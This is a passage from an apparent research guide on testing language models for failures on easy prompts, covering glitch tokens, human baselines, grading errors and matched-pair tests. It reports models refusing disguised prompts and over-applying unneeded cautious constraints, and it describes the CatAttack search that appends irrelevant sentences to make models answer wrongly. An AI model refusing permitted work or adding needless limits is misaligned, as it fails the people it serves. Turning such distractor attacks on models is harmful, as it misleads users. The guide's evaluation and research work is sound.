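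Tang and colleagues skipped the ranking and tested every token of ten open-weight models. They asked each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters, and labelled it a glitch token if any answer was wrong. The table gives the results for five of the models, including the share of glitch tokens that the researchers' repair method fixed.

| Model | Tokens in vocabulary | Failed any of the three tests | Failed the repeat test | Glitch tokens repaired |
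|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,256 | 17.2% | 9.1% | 85.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 128,256 | 12.4% | 7.8% | 91.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 262,144 | 13.8% | 8.3% | 89.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 11.9% | 6.8% | 87.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 32,000 | 19.5% | 9.6% | 81.5% |

The wider definition seems too loose for finding trivial failures. Models can also miscount the letters of ordinary words, as the "strawberry" case showed, so a wrong count is weak evidence of a problem with the token. Tang and colleagues point out that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes the counting test, which suggests that many of the failures are specific to the token. Still, using the repeat test alone cuts the total across the ten models from 265,098 to 146,079. Even that figure includes fragments that no user would type, and it comes from one run per token, with thinking off for the Qwen models.

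Some glitch tokens appear in ordinary questions. In one example, a model correctly identified "fort awesome" as an icon library but described "fortawesome", without the space, as a game about building forts. Tang and colleagues also sampled 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models and tested them in three practical tasks: answering a question about a name, copying text exactly, and completing an identifier in code. The models failed at least one task for 70.7% of the tokens.

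Commercial models are harder to scan because their weights are secret. For GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, Tang and colleagues cite posts by users. For GPT-5, they cite an analysis of GPT-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. That analysis suggests a way to test closed models that have an open-weight relative with a similar tokenizer. A tester can collect suspect tokens from the relative, then try the repeat test with them on the closed model through its API.

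Deleting the merge rule that creates a glitch token makes the model receive the smaller pieces instead. On Llama 3.1 8B, this fixed 36.8% of the glitch tokens but broke 9.7% of the normal ones, and the overall share of glitch tokens rose from 17.2% to 18.9%. Normal tokens break because the tokenizer builds some of them from glitch tokens. In Qwen's tokenizer, for example, deleting the rule for "rastructure" also splits "Infrastructure" into smaller pieces.

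GlitchPatch replaces glitch tokens in the input with normal tokens that spell the same bytes, leaving the tokenizer unchanged. For each glitch token, it lists the possible replacements, ranks them with a quick estimate, and tries up to eight on the model. It accepts the best one only if the model also passes four prompts that weren't used to choose it. Across the ten models, this repaired 85.1% of the glitch tokens and reduced their average share of the vocabulary from 14.9% to 2.3%. The best of three earlier methods, all of which need access to the model's internals, repaired 70.7%.

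GlitchPatch never changes normal tokens, so by design none of them got worse. The list of swaps is specific to one version of one model, so the developers have to rebuild it after any retraining. Building it took between 22 minutes and about two hours on eight GPUs. On Qwen3.8-27B, 5% of the glitch tokens had no alternative spelling, so GlitchPatch could not fix them.

### Adding irrelevant sentences

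A third way to search is to take a question the model gets right and add text that should not change the answer. CatAttack (2025) automated this for mathematics problems. An attacking model adds text to a problem, the target model answers, and a judge checks the answer. If it is still right, the attacker revises the addition and tries again. To save money, CatAttack ran this loop against the relatively cheap DeepSeek V3, then tried the successful additions on the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and a smaller model derived from it.

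Some of the additions worked on many different problems. The most famous, "Interesting fact: cats sleep most of their lives", more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. CatAttack reports an increase of more than 300% for its additions as a whole. Such multipliers can make the effect sound larger than it is, because the models rarely failed without the additions. A model whose error rate doubles from 2% to 4% still gets 96% of the problems right. Another addition, a question about whether the answer might be around 175, is a misleading hint that might sway a person too.

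This kind of search easily produces false finds because a model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose a model gets a problem wrong 10% of the time, no matter what an attacker adds to it. An attacker who tries ten additions will see at least one wrong answer with probability 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A tester therefore has to rerun the problem many times both with and without the final addition.

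DeepSeek R1 came out in January 2025, so these error rates are out of date. Testing the cat sentence on a current model would be simple but would take many runs. If the sentence raised the error rate from 2% to 4%, a tester would need roughly 1,100 problems with it and 1,100 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

Later searches have tried adding text that sounds relevant. *Adaptive Distraction* (Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a tree search to write context that is related to the question but irrelevant to the answer, and this also made models reason worse. Most of this work starts from benchmark questions, some of which are difficult even without a distraction. Li and colleagues instead wrote additions for everyday scenarios, such as the colour of the couch's cover. These are a better template for trivial failures because the underlying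 question is easy.

### Narrow searches and faulty tests

A search adapts to the models it runs against. CatAttack wrote its sentences to make DeepSeek V3 fail, and a ProbeLLM search follows the errors of a single target. Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one model on a small panel failed it, and they warn that the result is not a fair sample of everyday questions. A tester should try a prompt on models that weren't used in the search before describing the failure as a weakness of language models in general. Searching against only one model also makes comparisons between models unfair. A set of prompts collected by attacking Claude will tend to make Claude look worse than Gemini, even if a search against Gemini would have found just as many.

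The other weakness is that the test's questions or reference answers may be wrong. When Huang and colleagues had people audit ProbeLLM's questions, the auditors judged 93.6% of the reference answers correct and 96.4% of the questions unambiguous. The LLM judge agreed with the auditors every time, so the errors came from the questions and reference answers. These errors matter more as models improve. If GPT-5.2 gave the right answer wherever the reference was wrong, the 6.4% of references that were faulty would account for 6.4 of its 29 percentage points of failure, or more than a fifth. On easy questions that a model gets wrong only 2% of the time, the same share of faulty references would make about three in four apparent failures false. Easy questions probably have fewer wrong references, but the share would have to be far lower for most of the apparent failures to be real.

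This may explain another of Huang and colleagues' results. They repeated the search with two other models as the question writer. GPT-5.2 failed 32% of the questions written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 46% of those written by Llama 3.3 70B, a much weaker model. The other three targets also did worse on Llama's questions. Huang and colleagues conclude that the method works with different writers. Llama may have found more weaknesses, but more mistakes in its reference answers would also raise the measured failure rates.

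Even when every model fails a task, the task itself may be faulty. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) reviewed 125 tasks that every AI agent had failed in a test of work at a computer's command line, and found that 78 were sound and still unsolved. Of the rest, 14 had a broken reference check, eight ran into limits of the test's infrastructure, four could be passed only by exploiting a loophole, and for 21 the review could not establish that a solution existed. Short questions written by people are far simpler than these tasks, but they can be faulty too. Kelly and colleagues had 251 groups of related prompts left after human volunteers had tried to solve them, and a later audit removed 115 of these for faults such as ambiguous wording and wrong reference answers.

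## Checking that a prompt is easy and has one right answer

People often respond to reports of failures on trivial prompts by saying that the question was unclear or that humans would fail it too. Either objection can be right, so a tester should try the prompt on people before blaming the model. The car wash question is a useful case because critics have raised both objections to it and a large poll has collected human answers.

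### Is the car wash question ambiguous?

According to IBM, sceptics on social media took the wrong answers as proof that AI is not very intelligent, while defenders blamed the prompt, which one of them called a "Stupid and unclear example." The defenders have a point, because the prompt doesn't say where the car is or that the user wants to wash it on this trip. Someone might walk over to check the queue or the prices. Some people thought a good assistant should ask why the user is going.

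The usual answer is that listeners in ordinary conversation fill in the missing facts. When people say they want to wash their car and then mention a car wash, a listener assumes they mean to wash it there. If the car were already there, they would have no reason to ask about driving. IBM scientist Chris Hay says that a model that kept asking for the user's reasons "would get annoying really quickly". His colleague Marina Danilevsky agrees but questions what people hope to achieve with such puzzles.

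The models' replies are better evidence than either camp's intuitions. If ambiguity caused the wrong answers, they should make sense on some other reading of the question, but several that Wunderlich published do not. Claude Opus 4.5 advised the user to walk to the car wash and "then drive your car through the wash", although the car would still be at home. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that driving might make sense if the car had to go into the car wash anyway, and then chose walking. Both models had understood the purpose of the trip. By contrast, a grader should accept a reply such as "walk if you only want to look at the prices, otherwise drive".

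Some questions of this type have more than one defensible answer. In one of Tang's examples, the user has to get a boat repaired and asks whether to walk or sail to a dock 100 metres along the shore. The expected answer is "sail", because the boat has to be at the dock. But a boat that needs repair may not be fit to sail, and a sensible owner might walk over first to arrange the work. A model that answers "walk" has therefore not clearly failed.

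### What 10,000 people answered

Rapidata, a company that collects human judgements online, asked 10,000 people the car wash question for Wunderlich. The respondents had the same two options as the models and no further context. Of them, 71.5% chose "drive", with a margin of sampling error of less than one percentage point. Wunderlich had expected a far higher share.

The poll doesn't show why the other 28.5% chose "walk". Respondents only had to press one of two buttons, while the models also had to fill in a reasoning field. Some respondents may have answered without reading the question, but half of all random presses would land on "drive", so random answers could explain every "walk" only if 57% of respondents had pressed at random. It is more likely that many who chose "walk" made the same mistake as the models or had a different situation in mind. Asking for reasons and adding an attention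 check would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

The poll disproves the opening claim of Wunderlich's article that any human "instinctively knows" the answer. Most people do get the question right, though, while 33 of the 53 models never did in ten attempts and only seven beat the human average. More than a quarter of people answer "walk", so a single "walk" from a model is unremarkable, but a model that gives that answer ten times out of ten is doing much worse than people do.

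Wunderlich also writes that GPT-5, with seven correct runs out of ten, was about as reliable as the average human. GPT-5's score measures how consistently one model answers, but each person answered only once, so the 71.5% is just the share of people who chose "drive". Those people might choose it every time.

Earlier evidence suggests that people are worse at "simple" questions than researchers assume. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) re-examined a claim that people understand very simple statements better than language models do. People did well on the original task only when they could look back at the statement while answering. In a more natural version, they scored in the middle of the models' range. Those models are now old, but the result about people still matters for designing human checks. The journal version, *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle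 statements as well or better* (2026), adds that people and the weaker models both had particular trouble with questions where it may be reasonable to infer something the statement does not say. When human answers to an easy prompt are split, a possible inference of this kind is one of the first things to look for.

### Human baselines in published test sets

Four collections of easy questions differ widely in how well their makers have checked them on people. *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* presents SimpleBench, which consists of multiple-choice questions about space, time and social situations, along with trick questions. Tang's BrainBench has five questions for each of 20 reasoning traps. For *Blind-Spots-Bench*, Santelmo, Wei and colleagues (2026) collected questions from students on a graduate AI course at EPFL, a Swiss university. Each student had to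 propose five questions that looked easy for people but that leading models failed in October 2025. ObviousBench covers tasks such as counting characters, putting things in order and handling negation.

| Test set | Size | Human check | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleBench | 213 questions | Nine people averaged 83.7% | Claude Fable 5.1 86.6%, GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5% (September 2026) |
| Tang's BrainBench | 100 questions | No formal baseline | Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking 80.3%, GPT-4o 39.7% (March 2026) |
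| Blind-Spots-Bench, by Santelmo and colleagues | 235 questions, from about 287 submitted | Manual review, but no baseline | GPT-5.5 84.0% on text, Gemini 3.1 Pro 66.9% on questions about images (July 2026) |
| ObviousBench | Not published | Not published | None; the draft page has a placeholder table |

SimpleBench is the only one of the four with a published human score, and models have now exceeded that score. Gemini 3 Pro led the SimpleBench leaderboard in November 2025 with 76.4%. The September 2026 scores come from a copy of the leaderboard recorded by the browser company Tabbit.

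Nine people are too few to show whether Fable 5.1 is better than people at these questions. Each person answered 25 questions chosen at random, for 225 answers in total. Even if the answers were all independent, the 95% confidence interval for the human average would run from about 79% to 89%. Some people are better at such questions than others, which makes the interval wider. If the nine scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, it would run from about 76% to 91%. Fable 5.1's score, 2.9 points above the human average, is within both ranges. The baseline is good enough to show that o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024 that scored 41.7%, was far behind people.

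If a current model fails one of the questions, the human baseline can't show whether people find that question easy. The baseline has 225 answers to 213 questions, or about one per question on average. The nine participants were also native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, so they don't represent people in general.

"Human scores" can also measure different things. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* criticises the leaderboard of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract pattern puzzles. The 98% listed for humans on the first version was the score of one person who tried all 100 tasks. The leaderboard lists 100% for the second version, but the accompanying technical paper implies about 53%. This gap may be partly due to how the score is defined. According to *ARCANA* (2026), a newer puzzle test, the main human measure in ARC-AGI is the share of tasks that at least two people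 solved. If ten people try a task and each has a 53% chance of solving it, the chance that at least two succeed is over 99%. A high score on this measure therefore shows that the tasks can be solved, but not that most people can solve them.

BrainBench has no baseline, so its most striking result is hard to interpret. Every model got the same three questions wrong on every run. Tang calls these shared blind spots, but faulty questions would produce the same result. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* reviewed proposed tasks for AI agents and found that agents passed ambiguous tasks 17% of the time and broken ones 18% of the time. A sound but difficult task might have a similar pass rate. A smaller problem is that Tang's paper describes ten runs per question but reports totals out of 300 answers per model, which is only three runs for each of the 100 questions.

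Santelmo and colleagues checked their questions more thoroughly, removing any that seemed unclear or too hard for people. For each question they kept, they wrote down the expected answer, the conditions for accepting a reply and the common errors. They still list the lack of a human baseline as a limitation. GPT-5.5's 84% is not its success rate on easy questions in general, because the students wrote their questions mainly to defeat two particular models and the researchers removed the ones that models solved easily.

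### How to check a prompt on people

A single tester can copy Kelly and colleagues' procedure on a small scale. It matters because writers judge their own questions poorly. About one in five draft prompts in the study fell short of the required agreement. The steps below follow the procedure, with some additions for prompts with a hidden constraint.

1. **Write down the expected answer first**, with the reason for it and any other replies that would be acceptable.
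2. **Find fresh raters.** Nobody who wrote or reviewed the prompt should take part. If the prompt has gone viral, leave out people who have seen it.
3. **Give them the exact text and no tools.** Pen and paper are fine, but search engines, calculators and chatbots are not. Ask for an answer and a one-line reason, and record the time. Mix in ordinary questions so that the raters don't expect a trick.
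4. **Fix the agreement threshold in advance**, such as three correct answers out of four.
5. **Have another person review every wrong answer** and decide whether the rater slipped or the prompt is at fault.
6. **Test any rewritten prompt on new raters.**

Three out of four is a loose threshold. The table shows a prompt's chance of passing, depending on what share of the wider population would get it right.

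| Share of people who get it right | Chance of at least 3 correct out of 4 | Chance of at least 9 correct out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 1% |
| 71.5% (the car wash question) | 68% | 17% |
| 95% | 99% | 91% |

Four raters are enough to screen a large set of prompts, because a few bad ones will not change the average much. A public claim about a single prompt needs at least ten raters, and even if all ten answer correctly, about a quarter of people could still get it wrong.

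Wrong answers are easier for the reviewer to judge when raters have given reasons. Someone who miscounted letters will usually accept the right answer once they see it, but someone who chose "walk" because they pictured the car already at the car wash will defend their answer, and the prompt may need another sentence. Several raters giving the same wrong answer can mean that the prompt has a second reading or that they made the same mistake as the model.

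Researchers can test whether the wording caused the errors by giving a new group of people a version that states the missing fact, for example "My car is parked at home." If far fewer people say "walk", the original wording probably caused many of the errors, although the extra sentence may also have worked as a hint. If a model still says "walk" when given this version, missing information can't explain its error.

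### Errors in grading

A good prompt can still produce false failures if the grading is faulty. Reference answers are sometimes wrong, and *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) gives examples from older benchmarks. A grading program can also reject a correct answer because of its format. In *Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026), a small open model scored 0 out of 200, mainly because it did not end its replies with the required "ANSWER:" line. Spot checks showed that it had often reached the right answer in its reasoning.

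*Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) measured this problem by comparing two scoring programs. One required a precise format, and the other searched the output for the answer. The sample included 215 outputs that the strict program had marked wrong and the lenient one right. Readers who did not know either verdict judged 98.1% of them correct. Strict matching also lowers people's scores. In *ARCANA*, average human accuracy was 59.1% under exact matching and 69.7% when typing errors did not count. A tester who ignores typing errors in people's answers has to be equally lenient with the model.

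Lenient scoring programs also make errors. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the scorer took the last option mentioned anywhere in a reply as the answer, so a model lost the point if it gave the right letter and then explained why the others were wrong. By penalising longer replies, this gave a fine-tuned model a false advantage of 29.8 percentage points on one test. The researchers corrected the error by making the program read the requested answer line first.

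An LLM judge can grade free-text answers, but its grades need checking against those of people. Santelmo and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash, which could run code to verify things like letter counts. It agreed with human graders on 96.6% of text replies and 90.9% of generated images. That is good enough for testing a model that fails one question in six, but a judge's mistakes, like faulty reference answers, matter more when real failures are rare. If a judge wrongly rejected 3.4% of correct answers from a model that was right 98% of the time, the false failures would outnumber the real ones. LLM judges can also give too much credit to near-empty answers. *EvoCowork* (2026), a test of office tasks, found that some gave credit for empty or corrupt files.

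Missing replies should be counted separately from wrong answers. Santelmo and colleagues counted a question as wrong if the model gave no response after five retries. This is reasonable for a leaderboard, but a timeout doesn't show a lack of common sense. Before anyone claims that a model fails on trivial prompts, a person should read every reply the grader marked wrong and a sample of those it marked right.

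## Testing variants and control questions

When a model fails a prompt that people answer easily, the error could come from the task itself, its wording or the specific numbers used. Correct answers are ambiguous too, because a model that recommends driving for every errand will pass the car wash question. To tell these cases apart, testers write variants of the prompt that each change only one thing, such as the numbers, the fact that decides the answer, or a detail that should not matter.

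### Same problem, new numbers

*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment built around a family riddle called "Alice in Wonderland". The template begins "Alice has N brothers and she also has M sisters" and asks "How many sisters does Alice's brother have?" The answer is M + 1, because the brother's sisters include Alice. The researchers wrote four versions with small numbers.

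| Version | Alice has | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 brothers and 6 sisters | 7 |
| 2 | 2 sisters and 4 brothers | 3 |
| 3 | 4 sisters and 1 brother | 5 |
| 4 | 4 brothers and 1 sister | 2 |

Each combination of model, version and style of instruction had at least 30 runs. One style asked only for a solution, one told the model to think carefully, and one allowed no text except the answer. GPT-4 averaged 48%, but with every style it was right almost every time on version 4 and almost never on version 3. GPT-4o averaged 59% and Claude 3 Opus 51%. Most of the other models stayed below 40%, and many never gave a right answer.

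GPT-4's success rates differed by nearly 100 percentage points between versions, which is too large a difference for chance to explain. With 30 runs per version and success rates around 50%, a difference of about 25 points is enough to be statistically significant.

The low temperature of 0.1 probably exaggerated the swings. Suppose that at the decisive token the right answer scores 0.5 higher than the wrong one in one version and 0.5 lower in another. At a temperature of 1, the model would be right 62% of the time in the first version and 38% in the second. At 0.1, those figures would be 99% and 1%. Nezhurina and colleagues report that other settings gave the same main pattern, but anyone repeating the experiment should include the temperature that ordinary users get.

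On the versions with low scores, the most common wrong answer was M, which leaves Alice out. Because the same mistake dominated the runs, a majority vote among several answers would not have helped. Some weaker models also reached the right number through errors that happened to cancel out. The researchers read those answers and corrected the scores by hand.

The failure might have had a dull cause, such as trouble with family terms or with adding one. To check, the researchers kept the opening sentence and asked easier questions about it, with 60 runs per version:

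- "How many brothers does Alice's sister have?" (N) requires family relations but no arithmetic.
- "How many siblings does Alice have?" (N + M) requires addition.
- "How many girls are there in total?" (M + 1) requires the model to count Alice as a girl.

Models that scored near zero on the original question did well on all of these, and the swings mostly disappeared. The question about girls is the most informative control because, like the original, it requires the model to add Alice to her sisters. The original also requires the model to see the family from the brother's side.

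Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models fail to recognise that the versions share one structure. The controls support the narrower claim that the models could do each operation on its own. As the researchers acknowledge, the original question combines the operations and is harder than any control. This extra difficulty could explain a low average, but not why a model would nearly always solve version 4 and almost never solve version 3.

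The cause of the swing is less clear, because the versions differ in more than their numbers. Versions 2 and 3 mention the sisters first, and versions 1 and 4 mention the brothers first. Version 3 is also the only one with a single brother. These differences wouldn't confuse a person, so the failure is real, but a tester would have to hold the word order constant to attribute it to the numbers.

### Reasoning models and leaked questions

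The researchers mainly used new templates for models that reason before answering, because the original had been public for months. One new template replaces brothers and sisters with male and female friends, and adds that everyone mentioned is friends with everyone else and has no other friends. This also removes the possible objection that half-siblings could change the answer in the family version.

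DeepSeek R1 averaged 59% on the friends question, although it scored 97% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 53%. Both did much better on some versions of the question than on others. OpenAI's o1-preview was far more consistent. Across the friends question and two harder puzzles, o1-preview and o3-mini averaged more than 70%. *OpenThoughts* (2025) reports large swings in scores on the friends question for distilled models, which developers train on the written reasoning of a larger model.

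The most extreme score, 0.3% on the friends question, is the least convincing. It came from a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1 that scored 94% on MATH-500. Another distilled model of the same size scored 70% on the friends question. The researchers state that all the models followed the required answer format, but a score this far out of line is still a reason to check the raw replies, which they have published.

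The researchers also found signs of contamination. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, a month after the Alice question became public. The model was right nearly every time on all four versions, and also when Bob replaced Alice. But it did badly on a closely related, then-unpublished question that mentions both Alice and Bob.

To see whether training on the question could produce this pattern, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model that had scored close to zero, on examples made from the original template. Its success rate rose to nearly 100% on most versions of the original but remained low on the question with both children. This makes leakage a plausible explanation for Claude's results without proving it. A month is a short time for a new question to get into a model's training, although similar riddles about brothers and sisters were already circulating.

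A tester can use the same method on any viral failure. If a model answers the well-known wording correctly but fails an unpublished variant of equal difficulty, the correct answer is weak evidence of skill.

### What newer tests add

The final version of the Alice study came out in January 2026, but some of its newest major models, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini, date from January 2025. No one seems to have published a rerun on models from late 2026. The nearest equivalent is Kelly and colleagues' test of prompt families on current models. Other tests from 2026 suggest that the strongest models have become much more consistent, at least when they reason before answering.

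*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) disguises the text of competition mathematics problems in 13 ways, such as reversing the word order, and tells the model how to undo each disguise. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely unaffected, while the accuracy of open-weight reasoning models fell by up to 54% on average. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the disguised prompts, which is a different kind of failure. The problems are too hard to count as trivial, but the results show that the top models can handle far stranger changes than a different number of sisters in a word problem.

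*The Riddle Riddle* (2026) uses questions closer to ordinary riddles, and its results are less encouraging. It tests nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and concludes that they respond to how a problem looks instead of what it requires. All nine answered without extended reasoning, so the result may not apply when it is turned on.

### Choosing the variants

An older study shows how the choice of numbers can mislead. In GSM-Symbolic (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 school mathematics questions into templates and generated 50 variants of each. They tested 25 models and took the lower scores on the variants as evidence that the models did not genuinely reason.

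*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reanalysed 20 of the models, all open-weight. It gave each template its own baseline difficulty, because 50 variants of one question are not 50 independent pieces of evidence, and found a significant change in only eight models. The variants also contained larger numbers than the original questions, which the 2024 study had denied. After adjusting for the larger numbers, the reanalysis no longer found a significant change in four of the eight models.

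A non-significant result does not prove there was no drop, especially with only 100 original questions. But some of the apparent reasoning failure was probably due to harder arithmetic. The Alice versions mostly avoid this problem because they use no number larger than 7.

Random variants can also make a model look too reliable. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) searched templates for the names and numbers most likely to cause an error, guided by how far each of a model's answers strayed from its correct answers to the same template. Performance fell up to five times as much as with random variants. The models were older open-weight ones, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. As with other searches, the larger drop shows that bad cases exist but not how often they come up, so a report should state how the tester chose the variants.

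The template needs rules so that every variant makes sense. Mondorf and colleagues reproduce a GSM-Symbolic template about how long a cook takes to peel and sauté some shrimp. The total number of shrimp must be a multiple of both the number peeled per minute and the number in each batch. Without that rule, some variants would have a fraction of a batch and might have more than one defensible answer.

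*Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026) objects more broadly to templates, arguing that most studies cannot separate the effect of a variation from other demands of the task, such as background knowledge, multi-step reasoning or ambiguous wording. The Alice controls address part of this objection by testing some of those demands separately.

The variants described so far keep the same method of solution. When testers change a detail in a familiar puzzle, they want the change to require a different answer. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested 11 models on well-known logic puzzles and altered versions of them. The best models were nearly perfect on the originals and much worse on the altered versions, often because they repeated the original solution. The original puzzle is the control, since it shows that the model can handle a puzzle of that length and style. It can't show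 that the model worked the puzzle out, because the solution may have been in its training data.

### Removing the deciding fact

Li and colleagues use such edits to study hidden constraints. They keep the place but change the errand to one that does not need the car, such as buying a gift card at the car wash. The answer will change to "walk" if the model takes the errand into account, but will remain "drive" if the model treats driving as the safe choice.

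Their most precise experiment used seven open-weight models whose probabilities they could read directly. They asked whether to walk or drive to the car wash, added the word "Final:" where the answer would begin, and computed

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive).

A positive score means the model favours walking, and each extra point multiplies the odds of "walk" by about 2.7. The researchers varied the distance in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. As a control, they did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where it makes sense to walk if the shop is near and drive if it is far.

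In six of the seven models, the car wash score was positive at short distances and turned negative only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. If the need for the car had determined the answer, the score would have been negative at every distance. The car wash curve had a similar shape to the coffee shop curve but was lower. For Qwen3-32B at 10 metres, the score was 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash, so changing the errand from coffee to the car wash cut the odds of "walk" from about 4,400 to 1 to about 130 to 1. Despite this large drop, the model didn't favour driving until the car wash was 2 kilometres away.

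The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. Li and colleagues argue that it gave the right answer for the wrong reason. Its preference for walking was weak, at 0.9, even when the trip was for coffee 10 metres away, so a slight shift towards driving was enough to produce "drive".

The paper supports this account with correlations of at least 0.80 between the errand and coffee curves, for all seven models and three errands. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any two curves that fall with distance will correlate. A slope isn't a fault in itself either, since a long trip gives people another reason to drive even if they know the car has to come along. The switch from "walk" to "drive" is stronger evidence. The method also forces an immediate answer, so it doesn't show what these models would choose after reasoning.

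A sweep works only if the right answer is clear at every step. One of the three errands was replacing a flat tyre, with "drive" as the expected answer, but elsewhere the researchers list driving on a flat tyre as an example of a violated precondition. In another sweep, a nearby business became increasingly car-related, from a small convenience store to a petrol station with a car care centre. That petrol station could plausibly repair a tyre, and the researchers drew no conclusion from the sweep.

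### How common the error is

Li and colleagues wrote the 500 prompts of the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB) to find out how widely models miss hidden constraints. A hidden constraint decides the answer in 142 of them. Most of the others are variants in which the constraint is absent, the misleading cue is stronger or weaker, or the wording gives more or less of a hint.

Fourteen models averaged 84.2% on the 142 prompts. They were right only 61.5% of the time when an object had to be at the destination, as a car must be at a car wash, compared with 82% to 93% for the other kinds of constraint. GPT-5.4 scored 60.6% on these presence constraints and Llama 4 Scout 29.4%. In 19 scenarios with three versions of the same cue, accuracy rose from 70.0% when the cue was strong (for example, a car wash 50 metres away) to 84.3% when it was weak (two miles away).

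GPT-OSS-120B did worst of the 14 models overall and got only 31.7% on presence constraints. A tester who asked the seven open-weight models only the car wash question would have ranked it first among them.

When the researchers removed the constraint, average accuracy fell to 73.9%. This suggests that some models choose the cautious action even without the constraint, but the rewrites changed too much else to prove it. In one pair, the original is about a person who wants a clean car for a road trip, and the rewrite is about a person picking up a gift card for a friend's birthday. The two versions differed in length by ten words on average, and only four of 100 pairs met the standard that Li and colleagues later set for a minimal pair.

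### Scoring matched pairs

The stricter test, CORE-100, has 100 scenarios, each in two versions that differ by a small edit. In one scenario, replacing a couch that is too heavy to carry with a lamp changes the preferred action. The two versions differ in length by an average of a quarter of a word. Five people judged each version, and nobody saw both versions of the same scenario. At least four of the five had to agree on the action, and two other people had to confirm that only the intended fact had changed.

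The researchers rejected many drafts, including one scenario about replacing a watch battery, because many jewellery shops do it, and another because household bleach can chlorinate a pool. They finalized the texts before running any model on them, so model failures could not influence which scenarios they chose.

Ten models then answered each prompt seven times, choosing between two labelled actions. Let pA be the share of runs in which a model chooses the action that respects the constraint when the constraint applies. Let pR be the share in which it chooses that same action after the edit has removed the constraint. Li and colleagues define selectivity as

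S = pA − pR

and put it on the scale of an accuracy score with

SBA = (1 + S) / 2,

where SBA stands for selective balanced accuracy. A model that always respects the constraint, needed or not, has pA = 1 and pR = 1. Its ordinary accuracy on the constraint questions is perfect, but its S is 0 and its SBA is 0.5, the same as for guessing.

With the extra questions included, Claude Opus 4.6 drops from first place to fourth. It was right in every run when the constraint applied, so its pA is 1.00, the highest of the ten models. But it also chose the cautious action in 18% of runs when the constraint was absent, so its S is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82 and its SBA is 0.91.

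| | pA | pR | S | SBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.938 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.921 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.913 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.908 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.805 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.705 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 | 0.933 |

The exact ranking of the top models is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's selectivity (0.74 to 0.89) overlaps with those of the three models above it. It is much more certain that Opus 4.6 applies constraints that are absent. In 19 of the 100 scenarios, it usually chose the cautious action both with and without the constraint, and there was no scenario where it usually missed a constraint that was present.

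Li and colleagues call this error over-activation, and pR is its rate. Missing a constraint that applies is under-activation, with rate 1 − pA. The amount by which ordinary accuracy exceeds the paired score is half the difference between the two rates:

pA − SBA = (pR − (1 − pA)) / 2.

For Opus 4.6, this is (0.18 − 0) / 2, or 0.09. All ten models over-activated more often than they under-activated, so ordinary accuracy overstated their performance. The researchers also scored several prompting fixes this way, and few helped.

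S weights the two errors equally, though they often aren't equally bad. Someone who drives to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel, but someone who walks to get the car washed has to go home for it. The human raters also chose the cautious action in 10% of their judgements when the constraint was absent. Their score of 0.867 is somewhat generous, because the same judgements decided which scenarios to keep. I would not call a single unnecessary "drive" a trivial failure, but if a model's answer is always "drive", its answers don't show that it can tell the errands apart.

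Some models still made the car wash error. On the 16 scenarios with a presence constraint, GPT-5.4 chose the right action in 47% of runs and Llama 4 Scout in 28%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro always did. Opus 4.6 had scored 80.6% on HOB's presence questions, which it answered in its own words, so offering two labelled options may make the task easier. The CORE-100 runs date from July 2026 and do not cover models released later that year.

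### Grading both versions fairly

A matched pair needs a separate marking scheme for each version. Li and colleagues tested this by having GPT-5.4 grade 480 CORE-100 replies whose correct marks a simple program had already determined. When its instructions contained only the question, the right answer and the reply, GPT-5.4 agreed with the program every time.

The judge then received shared notes on the scenario, including the hidden constraint, such as "drive-through requires a vehicle". It still correctly graded all 360 answers where the constraint applied, but it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong where the edit had removed it.

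Much of the grading error came from the instructions, because the notes were false for the edited version. Testers can easily make this mistake, since they naturally write one explanation per scenario and reuse it. The grading alone would then produce a false finding that the model over-applies constraints. Where the model chooses between labelled options, a program can read the choice and no judge is needed.

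### Adding a clause that should not matter

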